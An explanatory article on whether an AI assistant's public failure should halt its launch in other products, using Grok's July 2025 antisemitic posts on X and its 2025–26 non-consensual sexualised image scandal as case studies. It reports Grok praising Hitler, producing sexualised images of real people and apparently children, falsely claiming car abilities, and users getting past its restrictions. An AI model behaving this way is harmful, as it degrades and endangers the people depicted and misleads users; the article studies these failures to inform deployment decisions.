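# Whether a public failure by an AI assistant should halt its launch in new products

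## One model in many products: what is shared and what can be halted

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from vast amounts of text how to continue the text it is given. Companies reuse these models, so the same model, or a close variant, may answer people on a social network, in a phone app, in a car and on a government agency's internal network. Each product or place where people use the assistant is called a surface. Google's Gemini runs on many surfaces, and so does Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceX Super Intelligence). When an assistant fails in public on one surface, its maker has to decide whether to delay launches on others.

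Whether an assistant's failure in one product should halt its launch in another depends in good part on how much of the assistant the two products share. Suppose a company's assistant already answers questions in the public feed of a social network. The company will launch it in a car in ten days, and a month later in an office suite that several government agencies use. One morning the assistant begins to praise a mass murderer in public replies. Engineers stop the posts by evening, but nobody knows the cause, and the company has to decide whether each launch should go ahead. Much the same happened with Grok in July 2025, when it made antisemitic posts on X just before its launch in Tesla cars.

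### From the trained model to the screen

A shared layer is a part that several surfaces use, and a surface layer is a part that belongs to only one, such as its instructions or data feeds.

The model weights are the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts to determine how the model continues a text. Surfaces usually share them, though not always in the same version. In June 2026 Musk announced that Grok 4.5, with 1.5 trillion of these numbers, was in private testing at SpaceX and Tesla, while X still ran on a model a third of that size, according to Prokerala's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). The Gemini name also covers many models. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* has separate entries for Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 3.8 Flash and several audio models. A brand can also include other companies' models. Constantin (2026), in *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus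 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*, reported that one Grok product would use a model from Anthropic, a rival developer. The imagined company therefore has to compare versions, not names, to learn whether the car and the feed might share a fault. Even identical weights can behave differently on different computers. The programmer Simon Willison pointed to a benchmark in which one openly published model, gpt-oss-120b, performed inconsistently across the firms that hosted it.

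After the main training run, developers train the model further to set its manner and teach it what to refuse. This later training changes the weights, so surfaces that run the same version share its effects too. But a company can also give one surface an extra round of training, so that the car's model is based on the feed's model but not identical to it. It is uncertain how many flaws survive that extra training. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), an early survey of models that many products adapt, called for research on whether such a model might cause uniform failures in everything adapted from it. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) tested whether decision systems with shared components give bad outcomes to the same people. Sharing training data reliably had that effect, while sharing a model had mixed results that depended heavily on how the model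 was adapted.

The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a company gives the model before the user's message, and it is mostly specific to one product. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the prompt for its Claude apps does not apply to the API, the connection through which other companies' software uses the model, and that chats with web search use other versions, which Anthropic does not publish. xAI publishes prompts for its chat assistant and for the Grok account that replies to people on X. Some instructions may still apply across products. Willison (2025) found signs that OpenAI's GPT-5 has a hidden prompt in addition to whatever an API customer writes. The European Union's code of practice for AI has signatories supply "the system prompt" in a report on each model, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). If an assistant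 runs in three products, that prompt may cover only one of them.

Many assistants also retrieve text in response to a question and give it to the model along with the user's message. The assistant in the feed would retrieve recent posts, and the one in the office suite would retrieve emails and documents. Those sources are specific to one product, but all products that search the open web share it, so a failure in one can affect another through search results. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it had none, so it searched the internet and found a viral meme from the earlier incident on X in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". xAI described the fault in a statement that Willison quotes, and changed the prompt to stop it. An incident on the imagined network could therefore reach the car as a search result, even if the car ran a different model.

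After the model writes a reply, other software may check it. Meta's *Generative AI System Card* lists additional safety measures against harmful or offensive responses among the steps at this stage. A company can run one output filter for all its products or a separate filter for each. A shared filter that misses a kind of abuse will miss it in every product. If the company adds a filter only to the feed, that filter will not protect people using the assistant in the car.

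The last part is permission to act. A model produces text, and software around it turns some of that text into orders, messages or calendar entries. Which actions the software allows is usually decided separately for each surface. Tesla told owners on its *Grok* page that the assistant "does not issue commands to your vehicle". By September 2026, according to The News International's *Tesla adds Grok AI assistant to cars for hands-free tasks* (2026), subscribers to one paid tier could use it in the car to order food, manage their calendars and prepare work documents. The connections to email and other services run through the Grok app, so permission to act is also partly shared.

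A model can behave very differently depending on the product through which it is accessed. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how chatbots respond to users who may be losing touch with reality, compared OpenAI's models in the ChatGPT interface and through the API. GPT-4o showed nearly twice the average intensity of negative behaviour through the API, and it referred users to help 40 times as often in the chat interface. With GPT-5 the gap was smaller, and the chat interface did worse. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in standard test scores. Such comparisons do not isolate the layer responsible, since the prompt, filters and model version may all differ at once. They do give the imagined company a reason to test the assistant in the car itself, whatever happened in the feed.

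### Why the same reply does different harm

Suppose the assistant wrongly states that an explosion has closed a city's main bridge. In a public feed, thousands of people may read the reply and share it before anyone corrects it. In a car, one person hears it, but that person is driving and may brake or turn suddenly. In an agency, an official may copy it into a briefing, and colleagues may assume a person has checked it. If the assistant has permission to send messages, it may send a false alert before anyone has read it.

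Which product is riskier depends on the reply. OpenAI (2025), in the Model Spec, its public statement of how its models should behave, gives as one example of risk a damaging error about a person that social media may amplify. The same error spoken to a lone driver reaches almost nobody. Digital Citizen's *What Is Grok in Tesla and How Does It Work* describes a test drive by the broadcaster CNBC in April 2026 in which Grok falsely claimed it could adjust the seats or the climate controls. That claim hardly matters on a social network, but a driver may look down to see why the seat has not moved. The audience also differs between products. WhichCar lists adult personalities for Grok in Teslas, including "Unhinged" and "Argumentative", alongside a story mode for children, and notes that Tesla has not detailed how it moderates the adult modes while the car is moving.

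### Incidents, expansions and the range of responses

An incident is harmful or plainly unintended behaviour by the assistant that becomes publicly known. Because only publicly known failures count, the record is skewed towards products where the public can see the assistant's replies. People see every failure in a social media feed, but a bad reply on an agency's internal network may never become known, so a product without incidents is not necessarily safe.

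An expansion is a launch on a new surface, to a new group of users, or with new powers to act. Ordering food by voice in a Tesla is an expansion that adds new powers on an existing surface. One expansion can quickly follow another, as Google's plans for Personal Intelligence show. This Gemini feature draws on the user's personal data. In October 2026, *Google brings Gemini Personal Intelligence to Android Auto* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that the feature was coming to Android Auto, Google's system for using a phone through a car's screen, and in the following months to cars with Google's software built in.

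After an incident a company can choose among responses that run, roughly, from mild to strong.

| Response | What the company does | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Changes one part, such as a line in the system prompt | Everything |
| Limit | Caps how much people can use the assistant, or how freely | Every surface, with less capacity or fewer abilities |
| Partial halt | Stops one feature, version, customer or group of users | The rest |
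| Rollback | Puts an earlier version back into service | The affected surfaces, on the older version |
| Full halt | Stops every expansion until stated conditions are met | Surfaces that are already live |
| Withdrawal | Takes the assistant away from people who already use it | Only surfaces outside the withdrawal |

A company can patch an assistant in minutes. In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), an xAI engineer said publicly that one employee had added the line and that the company reverted it immediately. Such a change does not alter the model's weights or any tendency it learned in training.

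*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a guide to responding when a model already in use turns out to be dangerous, covers the stronger measures more fully. The limits it describes include a cap on messages per hour, a reset after a set number of exchanges, and a bar on using other software. In one imagined emergency, a model begins to return answers unrelated to users' requests. An automatic trigger cuts off everyone except a short list of essential customers, which is a partial halt. When the cause turns out to be the model itself, the developer shuts it down. The developer does not restore any earlier model until it knows whether that one can behave the same way, since a rollback helps only if the earlier model lacks the fault.

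A full halt restricts future launches more than a rollback does, but it can disrupt current users less, and they may notice nothing. It needs a restart condition, which states the evidence required before a halted launch may go ahead. The nearest equivalent in O'Brien and colleagues' list is a moratorium that lasts until an independent review approves redeployment. Companies had withdrawn models before assistants spread into other products. Microsoft removed its chatbot Tay in 2016 after Twitter users baited it into racist and antisemitic statements, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Tay lasted 16 hours and Meta's science model Galactica lasted three days, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that other products had no time to become dependent on either. They worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw a model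 once many products rely on it.

A company can combine these measures, as *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) also stresses. The imagined company could patch the feed, launch the office assistant but not let it send email, and hold back the car launch. All of this assumes that the company controls access to the model. If the carmaker has its own copy of the weights, the company needs a contract that lets it order the carmaker to stop using the model.

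### The case for a full halt and the case against it

The case for a full halt treats an incident as evidence about both the model and the company's system of checks, which the products share. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) with the finding that decision-makers who share a scoring rule also share its failures. A fault in shared weights could likewise appear in the feed first and in the car later. The incident also shows that the tests run before the assistant went into the feed missed the fault, or that nobody acted on them. If the same people approved the car launch, with the same tests and deadlines, their approval is less reliable than it seemed before the incident, even if the cause proves to be a single line in the feed's prompt. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want a review after an incident to establish both what went wrong and why the earlier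 risk checks did not catch it. A halt also does less damage before a launch, because much of the damage from shutting down a live model falls on people who have come to depend on it, and nobody yet depends on the assistant in the car.

However, the fault may be confined to one product. xAI attributed the July 2025 posts to a change in code that was "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The company had an interest in that explanation, but it could be true, and a fault confined to the software behind a public feed gives little reason to keep an assistant out of a spreadsheet. The more likely it is that the cause lies in a shared layer, the more the incident should raise the estimated chance of failure in other products. Delay also means that drivers and office workers go without a useful product, partners miss their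 launch dates, and customers may move to a less careful competitor, a danger O'Brien and colleagues raise about cautious developers generally. Companies also learn from launches. OpenAI names iterative deployment, the release of models in successive steps, among the goals of its Model Spec, and halting every launch would stop small trials as well as large releases. A company with many products and hundreds of millions of users may also have incidents so often that a rule of halting everything after each one would block its launches permanently or lead its staff to classify fewer events as incidents.

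## Grok, July 2025: antisemitic posts on X and a launch in Tesla cars

In July 2025, Tesla began installing Grok in cars four days after Grok praised Adolf Hitler in public replies on X. Two days later, xAI announced a version for the US government. xAI and Tesla were separate companies at the time, both run by Elon Musk. Grok was already available on X as a public account that replied when users tagged it and as a private chatbot.

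### From the July 4 announcement to the July 12 apology

Musk had complained about Grok's politics for weeks. In June, after Grok told a user that right-wing violence in America "tends to be more deadly", he accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix (The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*). He also asked X users to send in "divisive facts", and some suggested Holocaust denial (Axios, *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender*, 2025). On July 4 he announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. That weekend xAI added a line to Grok's published system prompt telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims (Czopek, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, 2025). Another line told it to treat subjective viewpoints from the media as biased (Fortune, 2025).

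At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI updated the code behind Grok's public account. The next day the account praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and attacked people with Jewish surnames. Other replies described sexual assault. Gold reports in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* that xAI deleted some of the posts and switched off the account's replies at 3:13 p.m., though people could still talk to Grok on X's private tab. Michigan Public reported that the company also removed the line about politically incorrect claims that day.

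On July 9 Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. xAI released a new model, Grok 4, the same day, as Musk had promised on July 7. On July 10 he said that Grok was coming to Tesla cars. Late on July 11, Pacific time, xAI apologised, published its explanation and turned Grok's X account back on. Tesla began sending Grok to cars on July 12.

xAI did therefore order a partial halt: one account could not reply in public for a little over three days. The new model and the car launch went ahead without waiting for the explanation.

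### xAI's explanation and the evidence for it

xAI traced the posts to code that adds instructions for the bot before the model reads a user's post. According to the company's statement, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, the July 7 update brought back a set of old instructions that xAI no longer meant to use. They stayed in force for 16 hours, which fits the time between the update and the shutdown. Engineers then ran ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to find out which part causes an effect. They blamed three lines. One told Grok to speak bluntly and not fear offending the politically correct, another told it to match the tone and context of the post, and the last told it to reply like a human and keep people engaged.

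The mechanism is plausible because a bot on X reads the thread in which someone has tagged it. If the thread is antisemitic and the bot has been instructed to match its tone, an antisemitic reply becomes much more likely, and that reply becomes part of the thread the bot reads before its next reply. An assistant in a car has no comparable thread of strangers' posts to read. xAI also said the incident had affected no other service that used its models.

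An experiment by The New York Times gives the explanation some independent support. According to The Decoder, reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through its API, using system prompts that xAI had applied at different dates. By July 11, changes to the prompts had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions. A version for businesses, which runs without these prompts, gave much more neutral answers. A few lines of text could therefore change Grok's answers a great deal in one product without affecting another. But the experiment measured political slant and did not reproduce the hostile threads of July 8.

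Some of the behaviour began before the code change. On July 5, Grok wrote that Jewish people "dominate leadership" in Hollywood studios. Axios also cited Aaron Reichlin-Melnick, an immigration policy researcher, who noted that Grok had already used, hundreds of times, one of the antisemitic catchphrases it posted on July 8. According to Engadget, some of the Nazi references came without prompting from users, which is hard to explain as imitation of a hostile thread.

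Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suspected the problem was in the model itself. According to Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*, she thought xAI was probably giving Grok 4 a "soft launch" on X, and that a proper fix would probably mean retraining it. xAI later published an explanation that contradicts hers.

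Outsiders had few ways to decide between the two. xAI had begun publishing Grok's system prompts in May, after the X account inserted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated replies and the company blamed an unauthorised change. But Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending the politically correct appears nowhere in the published history. That fits xAI's account, since code elsewhere could add the line without changing the published file. It also means that outsiders could not rely on the published prompt to show everything the model had received.

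The prompt line about politically incorrect claims, which xAI removed on July 8, is not among the three lines it blamed on July 12. xAI restored it on July 15, according to The Decoder's summary of the Times analysis. BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* reports the opposite, that xAI seemed to have removed permission for such claims at that time. The two reports may concern different prompts, because Grok 4 had its own, which had allowed such claims since its release. If xAI did restore the line to the X account's prompt, it presumably considered the line harmless without the other three, but its July 12 statement gave no test result for that line alone.

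Grok 4 also had faults that the code change could not explain. When users asked only for its surname, it consistently answered "Hitler", according to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*. The cause was a web search that had led it to the "MechaHitler" meme. When users asked for its view of a disputed subject, such as abortion or the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, it often searched for Musk's view first. On July 15, xAI changed the prompt to tell Grok to form its answers independently of what Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok had said, and not to trust outside sources about its own identity (Willison, 2025). Within days of ruling out the model as the cause of the July 8 posts, xAI was also planning to change the model to stop Grok from consulting Musk's views. It had written that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok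 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

Even if xAI's explanation of the July 8 posts is correct, it covers only how the bad instructions reached the model, not why three lines about tone and engagement were enough to produce praise for Hitler. xAI wrote that the lines had steered Grok "to ignore its core values", and Musk's remark about compliance describes a similar weakness. How easily an instruction can override a model's usual limits depends largely on its training, which is part of the shared layer. Another model might have followed the same three lines and been rude without being antisemitic. The instructions could therefore have been specific to X while the weakness they exposed was present in every product using the same model.

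### What the cars received

Tesla's July update added Grok as a beta chatbot. It gave owners no new control over the car, and Tesla's older voice-command system still handled commands. The update went to US cars with an AMD processor and either Tesla's paid data connection or Wi-Fi, according to Electrek's *Tesla launches new software update with Grok*. Mathews (2025), *Elon Musk’s latest blending of business interests*, reported that new cars came with Grok installed from July 12. Drivers could open it on the screen or by holding down the voice button on the steering wheel. They could choose its personality from the start, with options including "Unhinged", according to the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2025.26* (2025).

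These limits made the launch less dangerous than one that let Grok steer or unlock the car. Only the people inside would hear an offensive reply, but they might include children. Tesla did not require a Grok account, and its page describes a guest mode. Tesla told owners that xAI processed the conversations and that Tesla could not link them to a person or a vehicle. That protects privacy, but it also means Tesla would have had trouble finding bad replies in its own records and would have depended on xAI or complaints.

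### Two government buyers, two decisions

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for US federal agencies, held back a Grok deal and later approved one. It had met xAI in June. FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* describes an xAI service agreement on a reseller's website, with a file marked as GSA-approved on June 26. The week after the antisemitic posts, GSA's leaders were still asking about the deal's progress, an employee told Wired, according to Futurism. Then, just before the planned announcement, staff were ordered to remove Grok from the contract offering. Two employees believed the posts were the reason, but the official reason is unclear. In August GSA opened USAi, a platform where federal staff can try different models, but did not include Grok.

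According to FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation* (2025), GSA's AI safety team continued its testing, examining Grok 3 and Grok 4. It tried to reproduce the reported faults, looked for their root cause and tested for systematic bias. The office of the agency's chief data officer then approved Grok 4 for use within the team's guidelines. On September 25, GSA (2025) announced an agreement to supply Grok models to agencies for 42 cents per organisation until March 2027.

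This was the closest the affair came to a halt with a restart condition. A customer held back one expansion, had the models tested for the known fault, and went ahead about eleven weeks after the posts. But the official who described the tests to FedScoop gave no scores or pass mark, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding they were. More than 30 advocacy groups objected in a letter to the Office of Management and Budget, arguing that Grok conflicted with the administration's own policy against ideological bias in AI. In 2026 Grok was still missing from GSA's own platform, USAi, largely because of safety concerns, according to people interviewed for The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026).

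The Defense Department moved much faster. On July 14, six days after the posts, xAI announced Grok for Government and a contract with the department worth up to $200 million. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI received similar contracts. Fortune (2025) noted that xAI was seeking many more government deals. In September, *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract* (2025), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, set out her objections, which included the antisemitic posts and xAI's access to sensitive data. She cited reports that xAI had been a late addition to the awards and asked who would answer for any failures related to Grok, according to *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags* (2025), also from her office. The contract was not itself a product launch, and the department announced only in 2026 that it would put Grok on its internal networks, so it had months to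 test the assistant after the award.

### Grok's later record in cars

In October 2025 a mother in Toronto told the broadcaster CBC that Grok had asked her 12-year-old son to send nude pictures while he was talking to it about football in the family's Tesla. This is one family's account, and it does not establish whether the cause was the model, the personality or a setting in the car. The reported danger had nothing to do with threads on X, so a test that only tried to reproduce the July 8 posts would have missed it.

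Tesla later gave Grok more powers. A December 2025 update let it add and edit navigation destinations. The summer 2026 update let it change the climate settings, make phone calls, play music and open the glovebox, according to Electrek's *Tesla's 2026 Summer Update* (2026). In April, Grok had wrongly told CNBC that it could already control the climate settings. A wrong destination would be a particular nuisance in Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi designed without a steering wheel or pedals, because the passenger could not drive somewhere else.

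Neither the mother's complaint nor the false claim about the climate controls resembles the posts of July 8. This is to be expected if xAI's explanation is correct, but it is weak evidence for that explanation because conversations in cars are private.

### Whether the explanation justified the launch

If xAI was right in every detail, the old instructions were in code that served the X account, and engineers had removed them. The car had no such account, could not publish Grok's replies and gave Grok no control over driving. In that case, a long delay would have been hard to justify, and cancelling the launch even harder.

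The July 12 launch is harder to defend. When Musk announced it on July 10, the public had only his explanation that Grok was too compliant, a problem that would follow it into the cars. xAI's engineers may already have known more. Grok 4 had come out on July 9, but the release notes for the cars gave no version number, so owners could not tell whether they were getting the new model or the older one. Tesla was also about to let drivers choose Grok's personality, including one called "Unhinged", just after xAI had found that instructions about tone could override Grok's values.

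A few tests could have shown whether the explanation applied to the car. The easiest would have been to record the full text the model received in the car, including anything code added, and search it for the three lines. Reading the published prompt would not have been enough, because the lines had never appeared in it.

Finding no trace of the three lines in the car would rule out that trigger there, but would not show how the car's model reacted to similar instructions. To test that, engineers could have run the July 8 threads through both the model on X and the model in the car, each with and without the three lines. xAI said it had replayed those threads to check its repair of the X account, so it already had them.

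| Result of the test | What it would suggest | Reasonable decision about the car |
|---|---|---|
| The X model fails only with the three lines, and the car model passes even with them | xAI's explanation holds, and the car does not share the weakness | Launch |
| Both models fail, but only with the three lines | The lines were the trigger, and the models share a weakness | Launch without the edgier personalities, or wait for a fix |
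| Either model fails without the three lines | xAI's explanation is incomplete | Wait |

Testers would then have needed to talk to Grok in an actual car, using every personality, with web search on if the car version used it. They should have repeated the hostile posts to it and asked for its surname and opinions, and some of them should have spoken as a child would. The rarer the failure they wanted to catch, the more conversations they would have needed.

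xAI's own testing also needed attention. The company said that it normally tests a new model together with the X account's special prompt, using the kinds of people found on X. The July 7 update either bypassed those tests or passed them, and xAI did not say which. If it bypassed them, Tesla needed assurance that changes to the car's instructions could not do the same. If it passed them, the tests themselves were too weak to rely on for the car.

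These tests need not have taken long, because xAI had found the three lines within four days of the posts and the car tests could have reused much of that work. Tesla was giving the feature away, so a delay of a week or two would have done it little harm beyond some embarrassment over Musk's promise. The evidence supported a short delay to the car launch until Grok passed these tests, but not stopping every use of Grok until xAI had retrained the model.

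## Grok, winter 2025–26: sexualised images and a fix that covered only X

Around the end of 2025, many people on X began asking Grok to alter photographs of women, without their consent, to show them in bikinis or see-through clothing. Some of the pictures were of children. xAI spent January restricting what Grok would do on X, but the separate Grok app and website kept producing similar images, often more graphic. During those weeks, the US Defense Department announced that it would put Grok on its networks, and xAI released a more powerful version of its image and video tool.

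xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 on a few stray instructions in one product. In the image scandal, Grok did what users asked, with no comparable accident to blame, and the dispute since then has been about what xAI chose to allow.

### What Grok did with people's photographs

A user on X could reply to a photograph, tag Grok and type a short request to alter it. Grok then posted the altered picture in the same thread, where the woman in it and her followers could see it. Some users went further and asked for sexual poses or signs of injury.

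xAI had months of warning. The news site 404 Media reported in May 2025 that users were getting Grok to undress women in photographs. Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, reports Virginia's claim that the company nevertheless gave image generation and editing to all users in December. If so, xAI expanded the very function that had already failed in public, and the flood of images followed within weeks.

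Reuters reporters watched public requests to Grok for ten minutes on January 2 and counted 102 attempts to put women in bikinis. Grok complied fully at least 21 times. The sample is tiny, but it counts requests separately from results. A researcher whose figures Bloomberg published followed Grok's account for 24 hours on January 5 and 6 and calculated that it was making 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudified images an hour, about 84 times the rate at five leading deepfake sites. That day was near the peak, so the rate is a poor guide to an ordinary week.

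The best evidence of how many images showed children comes from samples of the images. AI Forensics, a non-profit in Paris, examined 20,000 images that Grok made between December 25 and January 1. About 2%, roughly 400, showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. Thirty of those showed young or very young women or girls in bikinis or transparent clothes.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok posted on X between December 29 and January 8. It judged 65% of the sample sexualised, which implies about three million sexualised images in total. In 101 of the sampled images, the sexualised person appeared to be a child, which implies about 23,000 such images in total. Because that estimate rests on only 101 cases, sampling error alone means the true figure could be between about 19,000 and 28,000.

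Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok produced "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That figure is the middle of an estimate, not a minimum, and the campaign group's category of sexualised images is wider than most legal definitions of abuse material. The New York Times gave a lower estimate for adults, of about 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Counting finished images also doesn't show how many were made from a real person's photograph. But the two large estimates both put the total in the millions, and no plausible correction would reduce that to a few skilled users evading the safeguards.

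These counts all cover X, where Grok's replies are public. AI Forensics also recovered about 800 images and videos from Grok's standalone app and website, and Wired published the results on January 7. Almost a tenth appeared to show very young people in sexual situations, and much of the rest was more graphic than anything on X. The researchers could study only the files they recovered, so the proportion may not hold for everything the app produced. But before xAI announced any restriction on X, it had public evidence that the problem was worse elsewhere.

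### Three restrictions and what each left open

xAI and X announced their main restrictions one at a time, and each applied to only some of the places where people could use the tool.

| Date in 2026 | Change | What people could still do |
|---|---|---|
| January 9 | Grok's X account made images in replies only for paying subscribers | Subscribers could carry on as before. Everyone else could use the "Edit image" button on X, the app or the website |
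| January 14 | X said that Grok would no longer put real people into revealing clothes there | Users of the app and website could still make such images, and so could some verified users on X |
| March 19 | xAI limited its image tool in the app and on the website to paying subscribers | Subscribers could still use it |

The January 9 limit reduced the number of people who could make Grok post images in public, but it did not stop Grok from making them. X argued that payment made abusers easier to hold to account, which is a fair point when X has their card details. Rankin quotes the complaint by Virginia's lawyers that the limit "simply made that generation profitable".

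The January 14 block applied to subscribers too. Musk said that day that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". AI Forensics tested Grok again after the block and found that Grok's website still produced realistic nudity that Grok on X refused to generate. On January 26, CBS News reported that it could still get Grok to digitally undress people on X and in the standalone app.

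In the most systematic test, nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain gave Grok fully clothed photographs of themselves and colleagues and asked for sexualised versions. Grok often complied even when a reporter stated that the subject had not consented, a finding that The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) also cites. It complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) from January 14 to 16, and with 29 of 43 (67%) on January 27 and 28. These samples are too small to show whether xAI had improved anything between the two rounds. Assistants from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused all the same requests, so image models do not inevitably comply.

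In June, Wired still found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and of an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Instructions for bypassing the restrictions were circulating openly. SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in its stock market listing documents.

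In a statement quoted by Rankin, the company said that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it acts against their accounts and notifies the police. It did act quickly on X, where the main block came within two weeks of the first heavy press coverage, but outsiders could detect no comparable block on the app or website.

A request that failed in a public reply on X often succeeded in the app. The most likely reason is that xAI treated the fault as specific to X, adding a filter there without making the underlying model less likely to comply. Outsiders do not know whether X and the app ran exactly the same image model, or which filters each had.

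It was sensible to start with X. A public reply humiliates its target in front of strangers and gives other users the idea of doing the same, so blocking those replies prevented a good deal of harm quickly. But the fix should have gone further, because anyone could still make an image in the Grok app and post it on X by hand, with much the same result for the person in the photograph.

A partial halt would have fitted the problem better. xAI could have switched off the editing of real people's photographs at once everywhere Grok was available, left everything else running, and restored the feature once the same test requests no longer produced sexualised images anywhere. Nine journalists ran such a test in three days. The halt would have blocked some harmless uses, such as removing a stranger from the background of a holiday picture, but people could have managed without those for a while.

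### Imagine 1.0 and the Pentagon

xAI released version 1.0 of Imagine, Grok's tool for making images and short videos, on February 1. The new version made longer and sharper clips with better sound. The company said that people had made more than 1.2 billion videos with Imagine in the preceding 30 days, a period that included most of the scandal.

This expansion had the weakest justification of any that winter. It made the tool that had failed more powerful, so judging it doesn't depend on whether a failure in one product predicts anything about a different one. Four days earlier, Grok had complied with two-thirds of the requests in Reuters's second round. xAI would have lost some ground to rival video tools by delaying, but a few weeks would have allowed a retest.

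On January 12, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in a speech at SpaceX's launch site in Texas that Grok would go live on the Defense Department's network later that month, alongside Google's Gemini. He spoke three days after xAI's first restriction on X, and on the same day that Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X. In February the department agreed to let Grok run on classified systems, after xAI accepted that the military could use it for any lawful purpose. The military has since used Grok in Maven, which combines data from satellites, drones and other sources and helps commanders identify targets. Grok reached GenAI.mil, the platform through which the department offers commercial AI to about three million staff, in August, some seven months later than Hegseth had promised. The delay alone does not show that the images played any part in it.

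Hegseth argued mainly for speed. In his AI strategy, dated January 9, he told the department to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, where a model doesn't do exactly what its makers and users intend. He wanted several companies' models on the department's networks, and said he would not use models that "won't allow you to fight wars". The Pentagon may therefore have seen Grok's readiness to comply, which made it dangerous on X, as partly an advantage.

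In early February a coalition that included the consumer group Public Citizen asked the White House budget office to have federal agencies suspend their use of Grok. The groups called the sexualised images a system-level failure and cited the office's own guidance, which requires agencies to stop using an AI system if they cannot adequately reduce its serious risks. They also objected that outsiders cannot inspect Grok's weights or code, which makes it hard to check for faults before the model handles secret material. In March Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Hegseth that Grok's apparent lack of safeguards could endanger military personnel and the security of classified systems, and asked what assurances xAI had given.

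Some of this argument is weaker than it sounds, because an official who asks Grok to summarise a supply report is using it very differently from the users on X. The department knows who its users are and can record what they type, and nothing they produce appears in a public feed. A model that will alter a photograph on request may still summarise documents accurately, and the department may be using a different model from the one that made the images.

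Two parts of it do carry over. According to The Wall Street Journal, the General Services Administration had tested Grok's text model and found it too eager to please and too easy to mislead with false or biased data. That weakness matters a great deal in Maven, where an adversary has good reason to plant false data and an error could contribute to an attack on the wrong building. The images are also evidence about xAI's checks. Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that the team in charge of preventing major harms at Grok had two or three people for most of 2025. A team that small could hardly have tested each surface properly, so a buyer had reason to discount xAI's assurances and run its own tests.

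Hegseth based his case on the harm of delay, not on test results for Grok. The critics had good reason to demand results first, especially for Maven, but the images alone did not justify keeping Grok out of the whole department. A reasonable compromise would have allowed low-stakes office work on GenAI.mil while testers tried to mislead the model with planted data. Targeting work would have restarted only if Grok passed those tests.

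### Governments that blocked Grok, and what it took to return

Three South-East Asian governments blocked Grok entirely for their residents, a step xAI had not taken itself. Indonesia blocked it on January 10, Malaysia on January 11, and the Philippines on January 16.

None of the blocks lasted long. The Philippines lifted its block after five days, when xAI promised to remove certain tools that endangered children. Malaysia restored access on January 23, after X announced further safety measures, and Indonesia did so on February 1. The conditions for restoring access were thus mostly promises and announcements. Reuters ran its second round of tests after Malaysia and the Philippines had restored access, and Grok still complied with most requests in Britain and the United States. It may have behaved better in the countries that had blocked it, since X had said it would restrict some images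 where local law forbade them, but there is no published test from those countries to confirm this.

The blocks put pressure on xAI when little else could. But a government that lifts a block in return for a promise needs a way to check whether the company keeps it.

### Ofcom and the European Commission

The law limited Ofcom's inquiry in much the same way as xAI limited its fix. Britain's Online Safety Act covers services on which users share material with one another, search services, and services that publish pornography. X is plainly the first kind, but a chatbot that talks to one person at a time may fall outside the Act. Ofcom (2026) explained on February 3 that it therefore could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. It could ask xAI questions, and it was considering a narrower case about whether Grok checked users' ages before showing them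 pornography. Ofcom thus had less power over the standalone service than over X, although the standalone service had the more graphic material.

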